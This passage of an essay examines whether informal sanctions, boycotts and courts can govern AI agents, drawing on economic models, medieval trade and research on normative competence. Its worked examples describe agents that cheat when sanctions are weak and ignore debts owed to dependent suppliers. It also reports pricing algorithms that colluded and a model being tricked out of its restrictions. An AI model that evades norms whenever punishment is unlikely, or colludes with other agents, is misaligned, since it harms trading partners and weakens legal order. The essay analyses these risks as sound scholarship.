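Informal sanctions avoid the problem of proof, since the retailer can order elsewhere without an engineer's report. Economists call an unwritten promise self-enforcing if each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it and losing the relationship. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin 2003) shows that the best such arrangement can often be simple, with the same terms in every period. But the parties can promise each other less than they could if a court enforced their promises.

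In the simplest case, the supplier earns v each month from the retailer's continued orders. Cheating brings g once and ends the orders. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the supplier's agent gives to a dollar next month compared with a dollar today. It then values the lost orders at δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δ/(1−δ) times v. The agent keeps the promise if

δ/(1−δ) × v ≥ g.

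With $500 a month and a δ of 0.9, future trade is worth $4,500, and the agent gives up the $3,000. But δ reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will continue. If the operator may replace the agent next month, or the agent can come back under another name with a clean record, losing this customer matters much less to it. At a δ of 0.5, future trade is worth only $500, and the agent ships the hot lamps. The agent breaks even at a δ of about 0.86.

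Hadfield and Koh point out that the means of identifying AI agents and keeping records about them don't yet exist. Giving agents longer lives would not necessarily help. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei (2025) in which traders can manipulate their own records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived traders, but traders with lives of medium length can sometimes sustain it.

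The supplier itself may have been in business for thirty years and expect thirty more. If its agent valued future orders as much as the owner does, δ could be close to 1. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest something similar under the heading "selling the firm to the agent". For example, a system that tags photographs for a social network might be rewarded for the network's growth and advertising revenue as well as for correct tags, and penalized for bad publicity. The lamp supplier could similarly judge its agent by the year's profit instead of the cost per lamp. Hadfield and Koh say that developers currently tend to train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. Such an agent may have no use for money, which usually helps hold informal agreements together.

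Informal sanctions also depend on q. Suppose the retailer is certain to notice the heat. An agent with a δ of 0.9 that puts q, the chance of an objection, at one in five expects to lose only $900 in future trade, so it cheats. It would comply only if it put q at two-thirds or more. Other buyers may join a boycott, which would raise the amount at stake, but the agent would still have to foresee what conduct would provoke the boycott.

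### What audits, bonds and tolerance can do

Someone who believes in deterrence can accept all this and reply that law has never needed to close every gap. Becker asks "how many offenses should be permitted". A government could reduce offenses almost at will by convicting nearly every offender and setting punishments above the gain from offending. But enforcement is expensive, so he looks for the policy that minimizes the net harm from offenses (the harm less what offenders gain) plus the costs of catching and punishing offenders. Some offenses usually remain under that policy.

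Audits help a lot in the lamp case. Suppose the retailer tests a sample of each shipment, which raises p to 0.8, and holds back the $20,000 price until the lamps pass, so that the payment works as a bond. Even an agent with a q of 0.2 expects to lose $3,200 by using the hot component, so it leaves the component out. The agent risks no more than the price of the order, and it understands no more about lamps than before. This is the best argument against the view that law can't govern agents without normative competence.

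This works only if the retailer knows to test for heat. If it checks only brightness and wiring, p stays where it was. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring bonds or insurance can improve behavior but may keep out people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. In an example from his earlier paper, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage but causes $100,000 on average. Requiring every owner to hold $2 million excludes some who would willingly have paid the $100,000. Compulsory insurance tends to make the insured more careful when the insurer can observe their care, and less careful when it can't. Testing an AI agent might be easier for an insurer than watching a human employee, but that would depend on what the operator let the insurer see.

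Courts could also base liability on harm instead of breach. If the supplier must pay for every scorched shelf, whatever the contract implied, its agent needs to predict scorching and can ignore the customs of the trade. For physical damage, this removes much of the need for q. It helps less where people disagree about what counts as damage, as they might with a vase that some of them hold sacred.

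Whether the law should tolerate the harm that sanctions don't prevent depends on how that harm compares with the savings that deterrence would forfeit. Suppose an agent could make ten component changes, each saving $3,000, but one would cause $15,000 of damage and the agent can't tell which. Allowing all ten yields a net gain of $15,000, while a penalty that deters all ten yields nothing, so tolerating the damage is the better policy. If the damage were $50,000, deterring all ten would be better. An agent that could identify the harmful change would gain $27,000 in either case by making only the other nine. On these invented figures, normative competence is worth $12,000 when the damage is $15,000 and $27,000 when it is $50,000.

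This reasoning treats each mistake as separate. Hadfield and Koh note that copies of one agent may work for many firms and make the same error in all of them, so the mistakes don't average out. They compare this with the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. If 1,000 suppliers used the same agent, all of them might choose the hot component in the same month, and damage of $15,000 a contract would come to $15 million. A single test could then expose the fault in all 1,000 contracts, but possibly only after the lamps had shipped.

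## How law depends on the conduct of those it governs

A retailer that finds hot lamps in its shipment can stop ordering, but losing one customer may cost the supplier less than it saved by using the hot component. The threat would be much larger if other retailers stopped ordering too. However, they have no quarrel with the supplier, and changing suppliers costs them money. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast have tried to explain why such bystanders would join in and how they would agree on what counts as cheating. In their account, law depends largely on ordinary people choosing to penalize violations. If that is right, replacing some of those people with AI agents could weaken the law even if the agents never broke a rule.

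### Two buyers and a seller

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) leave the state out of their model. Two buyers order from the same seller in every period and pay in advance. The seller sometimes gets a chance to cut a cost at the expense of one of them. Nobody cares about fairness or about the other buyer, and no court can seize anything. A buyer can respond only by refusing to buy for a period.

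Suppose the price P is $10 and doing the job properly costs the seller c = $6, which it saves by cheating. If only the cheated buyer stays away for one period, the seller loses a profit of $4. That is worth $3.60 today if δ, the weight on next period's money, is 0.9, so cheating pays. If both buyers stay away, the loss is worth $7.20 and cheating doesn't pay. In general, a joint boycott deters the seller if

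2δ(P − c) ≥ c.

Deterrence therefore depends on the buyer whom the seller did not harm. A sanction from such a person is called third-party punishment.

The threat of a joint boycott is hard to make credible, because once the seller has cheated, a buyer would rather absorb the loss and keep buying. The buyers also disagree about what counts as cheating, because each judges by circumstances the others can't see. A buyer that keeps no stock may consider a late delivery a serious breach when another buyer would hardly notice it. Announcing a grievance afterward doesn't help, because the seller couldn't have avoided a complaint it couldn't predict.

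Hadfield and Weingast deal with the disagreement by adding a classification institution that everyone accepts as the authority on which acts are punishable. It might be a court, a merchants' guild or village elders, and it has no power to enforce anything. When a buyer complains, the institution declares whether the seller's act was wrongful, and both buyers boycott only over acts that it would call wrongful.

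The boycott still costs them something. Let V be the value of a proper delivery to one buyer, θ the chance in each period that the seller can profit by cheating her, and r the share of the acts she regards as cheating that the institution would also call wrongful. By boycotting for a period she gives up (1 − θ)V − P, which is what she would expect to gain even from a seller that nobody deterred. If her boycott secures deterrence from then on, she gains θrV in each later period. Boycotting is worthwhile if

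δ/(1−δ) × θ × r × V ≥ (1 − θ)V − P.

With V at $15, lowering θ from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the cost of the boycott to her from $2 to $4.25, and the institution then has to agree with her 63% of the time instead of about 7%. People will accept fairly poor rules if the alternative is frequent cheating, but someone whom sellers rarely cheat has less reason to help.

When a legal institution declares that a seller has wronged one of two buyers, each buyer boycotts the seller because of what others would infer if she didn't. Neither buyer knows whether the other still thinks the rules are worth supporting. If one keeps buying, the other buyer and the seller conclude that she has given up on the rules. Nobody then expects another joint boycott, and the seller cheats whenever it can.

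Hadfield and Weingast prove only that such an order can sustain itself. They do not model how one would arise.

### What the institution must be like

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, work out what kind of institution can sustain the arrangement by considering how the buyer decides whether to boycott. She has to predict how the institution will treat future cases, including some that only she can foresee, so its rulings must be public and general enough to reason from. They must be stable, because she bears the loss from boycotting now and benefits later. They must also be clear, and someone must have the final say where they conflict, because she will boycott only if she expects the other buyer to interpret them the same way.

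The institution must also be neutral. If its rulings depended on who was judging or who had paid the judge, she would have to guess at facts that nobody publishes. It must let her present her own evidence and arguments, because no institution could know in advance why a late delivery is so serious for her.

Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller had already listed most of these features as marks of the rule of law. Hadfield and Weingast derive them without assuming that anyone values fairness. In their model, an institution without these features would lose the volunteers who enforce its rulings. But the rules need to serve only those whose help deters violations. If two rich buyers can discipline the seller by themselves, the model allows rules that ignore a peasant who also buys from the seller.

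The argument is less complete on ambiguity. In the model, everyone who consults the institution's public statements predicts the same ruling. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that the arrangement could survive only a little disagreement, because each person must be confident about what the others will conclude.

This requires more of the members than obedience. The seller choosing a component and the buyer deciding whether to boycott both have to predict how the institution would treat an act it has never considered. Normative competence is the ability to make such predictions, and here bystanders need it as well as the party tempted to cheat.

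### Officials also choose whether to act

The economist Kaushik Basu argues that modern states depend on voluntary cooperation even though they have police and courts, because police officers and judges are people with interests of their own. A law is only words on paper, so in *The Republic of Beliefs* he models politicians, judges and bureaucrats as self-interested players alongside the citizens they govern.

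A traffic officer, for example, may write a ticket because he expects his superior to discipline him if he lets drivers off, and the superior may expect the same from someone above her. If they all expected one another to take bribes, they would take bribes under the same statute. Basu argues that a law works when it changes what people expect each other to do. This helps explain the common complaint in developing countries that good laws exist only on paper.

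Hadfield and Weingast accept that law coordinates expectations, but they think Basu's account leaves out a step. Punishing others is a burden, so people must also prefer life under the rules to life without them. In their view, government coercion alone cannot keep a legal order stable, and a government able to enforce whatever it liked could do without generality, neutrality and other such features of law.

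An official who refuses an unlawful order, or an employer who won't fire people because of one, limits what a government can do. AI agents could weaken that limit. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect agents to help decide whom to charge with a misdemeanor and who receives public benefits. Software that carries out every order removes the limit, even if it applies the written rules accurately.

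### Merchants at the Champagne fairs

The best-known historical case of enforcement without a state is the medieval fairs of Champagne, where Flemish and French merchants exchanged cloth for spices and luxuries from the Mediterranean. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, ask how merchants who might never meet again could trust each other. A dealer could show a good sample, deliver something worse and never come back.

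In their model, traders may meet a new partner in every round. Two honest partners earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Each trader deals honestly with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, whom he cheats. Failing to punish a culprit also breaks the rules. A cheat therefore gains α − 1 now and loses 1 + β in the next round, when a stranger cheats him instead of dealing honestly. Honesty pays if

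δ(1 + β) ≥ α − 1.

A culprit must also prefer being punished to cheating again, which requires δ(1 + β) ≥ β. With α = 2 and β = 1, both conditions hold if δ is at least one half.

Traders can be kept honest even if no pair meets twice, but everyone has to know how their current partner behaved in the last round, which is hard to find out in a large community. Milgrom and his co-authors argue that the fairs' judges supplied this information. A merchant asked a judge about a prospective partner before trading, and only merchants who had asked could later bring a dispute to the judge. Merchants asked in order to protect themselves, but this also helped maintain the information that kept everyone honest. A merchant who ignored a judgment soon had no one to trade with.

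Historians dispute that the fairs worked like this. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) find that public authorities enforced the contracts. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts and appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Town and church courts competed for the merchants' cases, and one priory's tribunal regularly sat until midnight on its last day. In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens goes further and calls the story of a separate merchant law a myth.

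This criticism does not affect the mathematics, but the fairs are poor evidence that boycotts can replace courts and better evidence that the two work together. The count himself threatened exclusion when culprits were beyond his reach. After Piacenzans robbed Italian merchants on their way to Champagne in 1242–43, he warned the city's authorities that he would ban all its merchants unless they compensated the victims.

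### When some of the customers are AI agents

Suppose a supplier has ten customers, each worth $1,000 in future profit. Cheating gains it $3,000 and becomes public half the time. If all ten customers boycott a known cheat, the supplier expects to lose half of $10,000, or $5,000, so it stays honest. Each willing boycotter adds $500 to the expected loss, so with n of them the supplier stays honest if

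½ × n × $1,000 ≥ $3,000.

If six of the ten customers boycott a supplier that cheats, the supplier breaks even. If more than four of the customers are agents that never boycott, cheating is profitable. With five such agents, the supplier gains $500 on average.

The decline would be hard to notice, because replacing the first three customers' purchasing managers with these agents doesn't change the supplier's conduct. Replacing the fourth makes the supplier indifferent between cheating and not cheating, and replacing the fifth makes it cheat. If only six of the ten human managers would have boycotted, replacing one of those six is enough to make it cheat.

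An agent may fail to join a boycott without being malicious. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer gives up today's purchase because she values later ones, but an agent whose goal ends with the current order has no later purchases to consider. Experiments in many cultures have also found that some people punish wrongdoers at their own expense, with no material benefit. An agent told to find the cheapest suitable lamp lacks this motive unless someone builds it in.

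The agents would not have to boycott cheats very reliably. If six customers use agents, and each agent independently boycotts a publicly known cheat one time in three, the supplier expects to lose two of them along with the four human customers, which brings the expected loss back to the break-even point of six.

### Whether agents should punish violators

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell conclude that AI agents will need to take part in enforcement, for instance by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. Otherwise, they argue, people who deal with agents instead of other people will have less reason to obey the law. The ten-customer example supports this reasoning, but passive agents do no harm if courts already deter the supplier, or if all ten customers would boycott and agents replace only two of them. Evidence is needed to establish how close real markets are to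 the tipping point, which probably differs from trade to trade.

An agent could keep all its promises and harm nobody and still fail to meet this demand, because taking part in enforcement means spending its operator's money to penalize wrongs done to someone else.

An agent that punishes also has to identify the right targets. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell imagine an agent choosing suppliers for a large retailer. In one version, many people on social media accuse a supplier of not paying its taxes. In another, a lower court has found the supplier guilty of it. In a third, the supplier has only expressed political support for people who don't pay. An agent that boycotted the supplier in all three cases would punish rumor and opinion along with crime. The three researchers do not want agents to pressure trading partners over party politics, and they admit that even a highly competent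 agent would struggle with cases like these, because communities disagree about the answers.

Mistakes become more dangerous if the agents share a model. Suppose the supplier makes a harmless change, and six of its customers use agents that each have a one in six chance of misreading it as a violation. The supplier loses one customer on average, whether or not the agents err independently. If they do, it loses all six only once in about 47,000 cases. If they are copies that always judge alike, it loses all six, and $6,000 of profit, one time in six. A small firm that could survive losing an occasional customer could still go bankrupt from losing all six at once.

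Agents could also use coordinated punishment for bad ends. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and point to similar evidence from German gasoline retailing after 2017. Agents that can jointly boycott cheats might also boycott a firm that undercuts their operators' prices. Competition law already restricts some agreements among rivals to refuse to deal with a firm, so operators might have to show that their agents acted independently.

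It is doubtful that operators would allow boycotts at all. Suppose another supplier would charge one of the ten customers $200 more. That customer's boycott makes a difference only if exactly five others take part, because six or more would deter the current supplier without it, and four or fewer would be too few even with it. The operator will therefore usually save $200 by telling its agent to keep buying. Hadfield and Weingast avoid this temptation by assuming two buyers who are both indispensable. Human firms face it too, and agents may lower the cost of a boycott by making it cheaper to search for another supplier.

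The merchants in Milgrom and colleagues' model resist the temptation to keep trading with cheaters by punishing anyone who does, but that requires someone to watch who is still buying from whom. Tying enforcement to something an agent's operator wants looks more practical. A marketplace could offer dispute resolution only to buyers whose agents checked a seller's standing before ordering, much as the judges in the model serve only merchants who asked about a trading partner first. Legislators could also impose a duty to refuse trade with cheaters, which Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell compare to the rule that banks must refuse to serve people engaged in crime.

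### Courts and blacklists as substitutes

Formal penalties can make up for missing boycotters. Suppose a court catches the supplier and proves the case one time in ten. With n boycotters, the fine needed to make cheating break even is

$30,000 − $5,000 × n.

A $5,000 fine is enough when there are five boycotters, but when there are none the court has to threaten a $30,000 fine, which a small supplier may not have the money for. Formal enforcement therefore works best as a supplement to boycotts.

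A programmed blacklist is a more serious challenge to the claim that agents must be competent punishers. If every agent checks a list before ordering and refuses to deal with the suppliers on it, all ten customers boycott, and the agents need no understanding of norms. The list may also make cheating more likely to be exposed. If it raised the chance of exposure from 0.5 to 0.8, four boycotters would be enough, since the supplier would expect to lose $3,200. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell themselves suggest a state service that agents could query to learn whether a valid court order exists.

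Whoever keeps the list now has to make the difficult judgments. That person has to separate rumors from findings, hear the supplier's side and decide when to remove a name, and a mistake affects every customer at once. Suppliers would have a reason to bribe the keeper, and their rivals would have a reason to file false complaints. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to ruin honest merchants' reputations unless they pay him, and find that the system can survive some such threats. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the keeper is a classification institution and needs the same clarity, neutrality and openness as a court.

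A list also works only after someone has judged the conduct. The lamp supplier would be listed only after a retailer had noticed the heat, complained, and persuaded the list's keeper that the contract ruled out this component even though it did not mention components. Until then, every agent relying on the list would keep ordering the lamps.

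## What normative competence consists of

An agent can use a blacklist to avoid suppliers that someone has already judged, but it also has to act in cases that nobody has judged yet. The title of Hadfield's chapter in Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli's *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the strong form of the thesis: "Can AI Be Governed? Only If We Build Normatively Competent AI". How demanding that condition is depends on what competence includes, which researchers disagree about.

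### Learning from sanctions and predicting them

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell define normative competence as an agent's computational ability to notice when others sanction it, work out which of its acts provoked them, and change its later conduct accordingly. Suppose the retailer's orders fall by half in the month after the hot lamps arrive. The supplier's agent must recognize that the fall is a reaction to something it did, not a seasonal dip. It must then trace the reaction to the new component, even though the price or a late truck could also explain it. Finally, it must go back to the old part and ideally avoid similar changes, such as a plug that gets warm.

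The agent needs this knowledge when it is about to do something new. According to the essay, it must then predict how the community's institutions, from courts to custom, would classify the act, predict how likely punishment is, and decide what to do in light of that risk. In terms of the deterrence condition, it has to estimate the probability q that the act counts as a violation, the probability p of a penalty, and the size F of that penalty.

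In the essay, the retailer's purchasing agent has to deal with a supplier accused of not paying its taxes and with another that has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills. The second supplier wants the money before it delivers the current order. In one version it needs to keep the retailer as a customer, and in another the retailer needs to keep it as a supplier.

Classification is not straightforward, even though a court has already ruled that the retailer owes the money. The essay points out that it is unclear how quickly a debtor must pay such a judgment and when it may refuse. A month's delay might offend nobody if the retailer is about to appeal, so the agent has to find out whether an appeal is planned and what is usual in the trade.

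The likely punishment for ignoring a judgment depends on which supplier won it. Say the judgment is for $5,000, and losing the supplier would cost the retailer $20,000. A dependent supplier has perhaps a 5% chance of walking away, an expected cost of $1,000. There may also be a 20% chance that other suppliers hear of the unpaid judgment and demand payment in advance, at a cost of $10,000, which adds $2,000. If the dependent supplier never asks the court to collect, refusing to pay saves $5,000 and costs $3,000 on average. A stronger supplier is 80% likely to walk away, which raises the average cost of refusing to $18,000. An agent that predicts all this correctly and cares only about the retailer's money pays the stronger supplier and ignores the judgment in favor of the dependent one.

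Communities also differ in how they punish people who break norms. Psychologists call the norms about punishment metanorms, and *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) examines how people learn them by watching others. An agent that learned in one trade that an unpaid bill brings a polite reminder could badly misjudge another trade where an unpaid bill ends the relationship.

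Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also define competence mathematically. They consider a range of communities that an agent might enter, each with its own rules and habits of punishment. The agent is competent to within ε if it does at most ε worse across that range than an agent that knew the rules and punishments from the start. If the informed agent would earn $50,000 a year on average and the newcomer earns $48,000, the newcomer is competent to within $2,000. Some shortfall may be unavoidable. For example, if the only way to learn a rule is to break it, every newcomer is punished for at least one violation. The researchers conjecture that newcomers can learn the rules of human communities more easily than that, because these communities have many rules and visible institutions.

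### The impartial spectator

One model of a competent agent comes from Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and moral philosopher. Smith thought that when people consider how to act, they imagine how an impartial spectator, a fair-minded observer who knows the facts, would judge them by their community's standards.

The spectator's judgment can differ from what people say. If the retailer never opens a lamp, nobody blames the supplier for the hot component, but a well-informed observer would. If a false rumor spread that a cool component was dangerous, people would blame the supplier unfairly. Smith's moral person tries to avoid being "the natural and proper object of blame", whether or not anyone finds out.

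An impartial spectator would tell the retailer's agent to pay both suppliers, because a court has found that the retailer owes each of them the money. An agent guided by the spectator still has to predict how its community would classify an act, but it doesn't let the chance of escaping punishment decide what it does. Smith's spectator therefore represents more than competence. Hadfield and her co-authors accept this and describe Smith's moral agents as both normatively competent and normatively compliant.

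They propose a separate measure for compliance, called sanction regret. It counts the punishable acts an agent commits beyond those of an agent that follows the community's rules, giving less weight to later acts. An agent that ignored twelve judgments won by weak suppliers, without consequence, could be perfectly competent and still have twelve violations against it. The measure suits a simulation, where researchers can see every act, but in a real market nobody could count the violations that went unnoticed.

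### Fixed rules against reading the situation

Developers mostly try to make AI systems behave well by other means. In preference training, people choose the better of two answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. In constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers against a set of written principles. An operator can also write norms into the prompt, the instructions an agent receives with its task. In each case, someone supplies the norms in advance.

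Hadfield argues that this fails because norms depend on the group and the situation. Suppose a developer gives an image generator the rule that it is bad to draw only white men, and a user asks for German soldiers in 1943. The generator applies the rule and draws something no human designer would, because a designer would know the context or ask about it. The designer's customer might be a history professor, or Lin-Manuel Miranda, whose musical *Hamilton* cast actors of color as America's founders.

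Norms also change. American businesses could once turn customers away because of their race, and drivers could once leave their seatbelts off. A model trained on old text may learn outdated norms. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of researchers who train artificial agents on children's stories, but stories written even ten years ago may reflect parenting norms that are now out of fashion.

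Some norms are also arbitrary, so no general principle implies them. An agent could deduce from a safety principle that a lamp shouldn't burn anyone, but it couldn't deduce what color to wear to a funeral. Principles that apply still need interpretation. Hadfield points out that a phrase like "due process" in a constitution means little without courts that decide what it requires and procedures for choosing the judges.

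Defenders of constitutional AI can reply that a charter need not be rigid. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution in 2026. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the document distinguishes clear rules, which are predictable and easy to check but can go wrong in unforeseen situations, from judgment, which can adapt. The paper describes a charter that favors judgment as more robust to change, at least in principle.

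This answers the objection about rigidity, but good judgment does not give a model information it lacks. The supplier's agent can't deduce which changes its trade punished last month. An agent with good judgment could find out, though, so the two approaches are easier to combine than Hadfield's contrast suggests, and she and her co-authors call the existing methods worth pursuing. Fixed content also has an advantage they discuss less, because an agent that took all its norms from its surroundings would learn to cheat in a market where cheating was common.

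### Silly rules

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that arbitrary norms matter a great deal, even though breaking them harms nobody directly. They call a rule important if other people gain directly when someone follows it, as with a speed limit, and silly if nobody does, as with many dress codes. The label "silly" is deliberately provocative, because such rules can mean a lot to the people who live by them.

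Their example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, using only dark feathers and keeping the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips in one season, they used nine of the 402 arrows they carried and shot most of their game with a shotgun. The other men mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialize with the rest of the village. An AI system that learned arrow-making by working out which steps help an arrow fly would probably ignore the smoke and the color of the feathers, and so break the rules of the people it was learning from.

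To explain why groups might benefit from such rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members who rely on bystanders for enforcement. In each encounter, an outsider breaks a rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider complies and loses 1 when it doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing. Members know all the rules but not how many other members are punishers. Apart from the cost of enforcement, membership is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers, and members leave when they conclude that it isn't worthwhile.

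Each member estimates the share of punishers as

α / (α + β),

where α and β reflect its initial beliefs and rise by one for each punisher or non-punisher it meets. A confident member might start with α at 30 and β at 20, an estimate of 60%. Meeting one non-punisher lowers this to 59%. A member with shaken confidence might start at 1.2 and 0.8, which is also 60%, but the same meeting lowers its estimate to 40%. Silly rules help because they let members observe bystanders when nothing is at stake. If nine encounters in ten involve silly rules, a member sees ten bystanders for every one that could cost it something.

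When 60% of a group were punishers but confidence was low, about three quarters of the groups with many silly rules still existed after 250 rounds, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% were punishers, members no longer benefited from staying. Groups with many silly rules then broke up within a few rounds, while the others lasted longer. Silly rules thus helped members find out sooner whether to stay or leave.

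Silly rules are an advantage only if punishers lose little by showing, in every encounter, that they will punish. In a group with 60% punishers, a member can expect to gain 0.1 from each important encounter, since it is the victim half the time. If a punisher loses 0.02 each time it shows willingness, and nine in ten encounters involve silly rules, it loses 0.2 for each important encounter, twice what it gains. In the simulation, groups like this collapsed quickly. Silly rules also brought only losses when members already had a good idea of how many others would punish.

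In the lamp trade, a silly rule might be that sellers answer every inquiry before noon. A new agent that sees buyers drop a seller over a late reply can learn that buyers in this trade act on violations, without shipping any hot lamps itself. But the inference works only if the buyers who care about late replies also care about heat. The simulation assumes this, since its punishers punish every violation. It also assumes that everyone already knows the rules, so it shows how a newcomer can judge whether enforcement works, but not how it would learn the rules.

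Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system that can't tell silly rules from important ones could expect safety rules to vary from place to place as much as dress codes do. It could also cut back on all rules equally when it can't follow every one. For example, a supplier's agent that was short of time might answer its inquiries by noon but skip a heat test.

### Teaching taboos to learning agents

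A later experiment, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), tested whether silly rules also help agents learn to punish and obey in the first place. The agents were small neural networks that began with no knowledge of the world and learned by trial and error from rewards.

In each episode of 1,000 steps, eight agents from a population of twelve collected berries on a grid. The berries came in 24 colors, one of which was poisonous. An agent normally earned 4 points per berry, but starting 100 steps after it ate a poisonous one, it earned only 1. The delay made it very hard to connect the loss with the berry that caused it. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at one another, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target.

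Each population trained with no taboos, a taboo on the poisonous berry, or taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. An agent that ate a taboo berry changed color, which the other agents could see but it could not. Shooting an agent that had changed color earned the shooter 35 points, a net gain of 15.

Populations without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. Populations with taboos first stopped shooting innocent agents, then became better at hitting offenders, and only then began to avoid the taboo berries. Adding a second, pointless taboo led to more violations and punishment early on, but agents with two taboos later ate fewer forbidden berries and spent less time poisoned than agents with one. Some populations with a single taboo went back to shooting innocent agents, but none with two did.

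The gain in total points from the extra taboo was more limited. Köster and colleagues found a clear advantage only in the third and fourth of ten training periods. The advantage tended to be larger, though not consistently, when more kinds of berry or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify. They published a later version of the study as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

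These agents learned much less than the definition of competence requires. The program set which berries were taboo, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for shooting them, so no agent had to work out what its community objected to or why punishment was worthwhile. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show how norms arise.

### Rival accounts

Hadfield and her co-authors define competence through sanctions, but a newcomer can also learn norms from what people avoid doing. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents inferred norms by watching experienced agents, without any punishment. Newcomers learned the norms quickly, and the norms survived as the population changed. In a well-behaved community, newcomers may learn more from what people avoid than from sanctions, because there are few punishments to see.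 The Knight essay also treats a profitable act that people reliably avoid as evidence of a norm. The agents in the 2024 simulations follow the norms they infer, but the paper leaves open what would motivate them to do so.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) also connects norms with sanctions, which it takes to include approval as well as disapproval. It defines a behavior as a norm if a convention among strangers encourages it or discourages the alternative. It also argues that people usually follow norms by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text, whereas Hadfield has them estimating a penalty and weighing it. For example, people in a conversation stand where someone in their position would stand, but could not state the rule about distance. An agent built this way could behave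 competently without making the explicit predictions described in the Knight essay.

Leibo and colleagues also reject the alignment framing because they think it assumes that a society has some shared goal for AI to discover. They think people disagree deeply about values and live together anyway, thanks to norms, courts and legislatures. They add that appropriate behavior isn't always good. Slave-owning societies considered slavery appropriate, and an agent that learned such a society's norms perfectly would have come to support slavery.

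Other writers think an agent should understand the reasons for norms. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, list normatively competent agents among five areas that need what they call thick models of value. These models would distinguish values and norms from fads and addictions, and would record what justifies the values and norms. Preference data can show that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but not why, so the data don't include reasons the groups could debate. Principles written as plain text leave too much to interpretation, and automated moderators end up banning members of minorities for reclaiming slurs used against them.

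Reasons help an agent handle new cases. If it knows that buyers object to hot lamps because of burns and scorched shelves, it can work out that they would object to a bulb that shatters, even if it has never seen anyone punished for one. But reasons help little with silly rules, since nothing about hunting explains why the feathers must be dark. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

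*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that an agent interpret a rule by considering what the people affected would agree to. For example, a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles might stop applying once the emergency was over. This approach resembles the officious bystander test in contract law, and an agent could use it even if no one had yet been punished for breaking a rule. But the agent could still get a ticket if the local police enforced the sign anyway.

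### What language models may already know

Leibo and colleagues think language models have removed much of the original difficulty. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described a cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers but put aside a stray cellphone. This seemed hard because someone would have had to write the distinction into the robot's reward. A language model can already infer that candy wrappers seldom belong to anyone, and its operator can tell it to behave like a human janitor. Leibo and colleagues expect a different failure, in which the model stops following its assigned role, for instance when a user tricks it into dropping its restrictions.

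If they are right, an agent could conduct most ordinary business without any special skill in reading sanctions. Hadfield accepts that this is an open question and that models may not need an added component to direct their attention to what a community punishes.

Training text probably helps more with classification than with predicting punishment. Any law textbook explains that debtors should pay court judgments, but none says whether other suppliers would hear about a particular unpaid judgment. An agent that can't predict punishment won't necessarily violate norms. If it overestimates the risk, it will comply more than its operator's interests require, but if it underestimates the risk, it may comply less. Training text also helps little with norms that arose after training ended or that nobody has written down.

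Wynn and colleagues used 48 arbitrary norms to separate learning from stored knowledge. Some came from a benchmark of checkable instructions, such as writing more than 400 words, and others used made-up words. The agents were not told the norms and had to infer them from the community's reactions. An agent that succeeds must have learned from those reactions, but it might still misjudge a change to a hotter component, because that judgment requires a sense of how much the change matters to the buyer.

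## How well current AI agents learn unwritten norms

Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models can learn unwritten norms by placing a newcomer among AI agents that share their reasoning only with those who follow an unstated norm.

### A norm enforced by silence

The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a small language model from Google. The other members, which Wynn and colleagues call background agents, were two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. All three answered difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and discussed each one for three rounds. Seeing the others' reasoning made the newcomer more accurate, so it had a reason to stay in the conversation.

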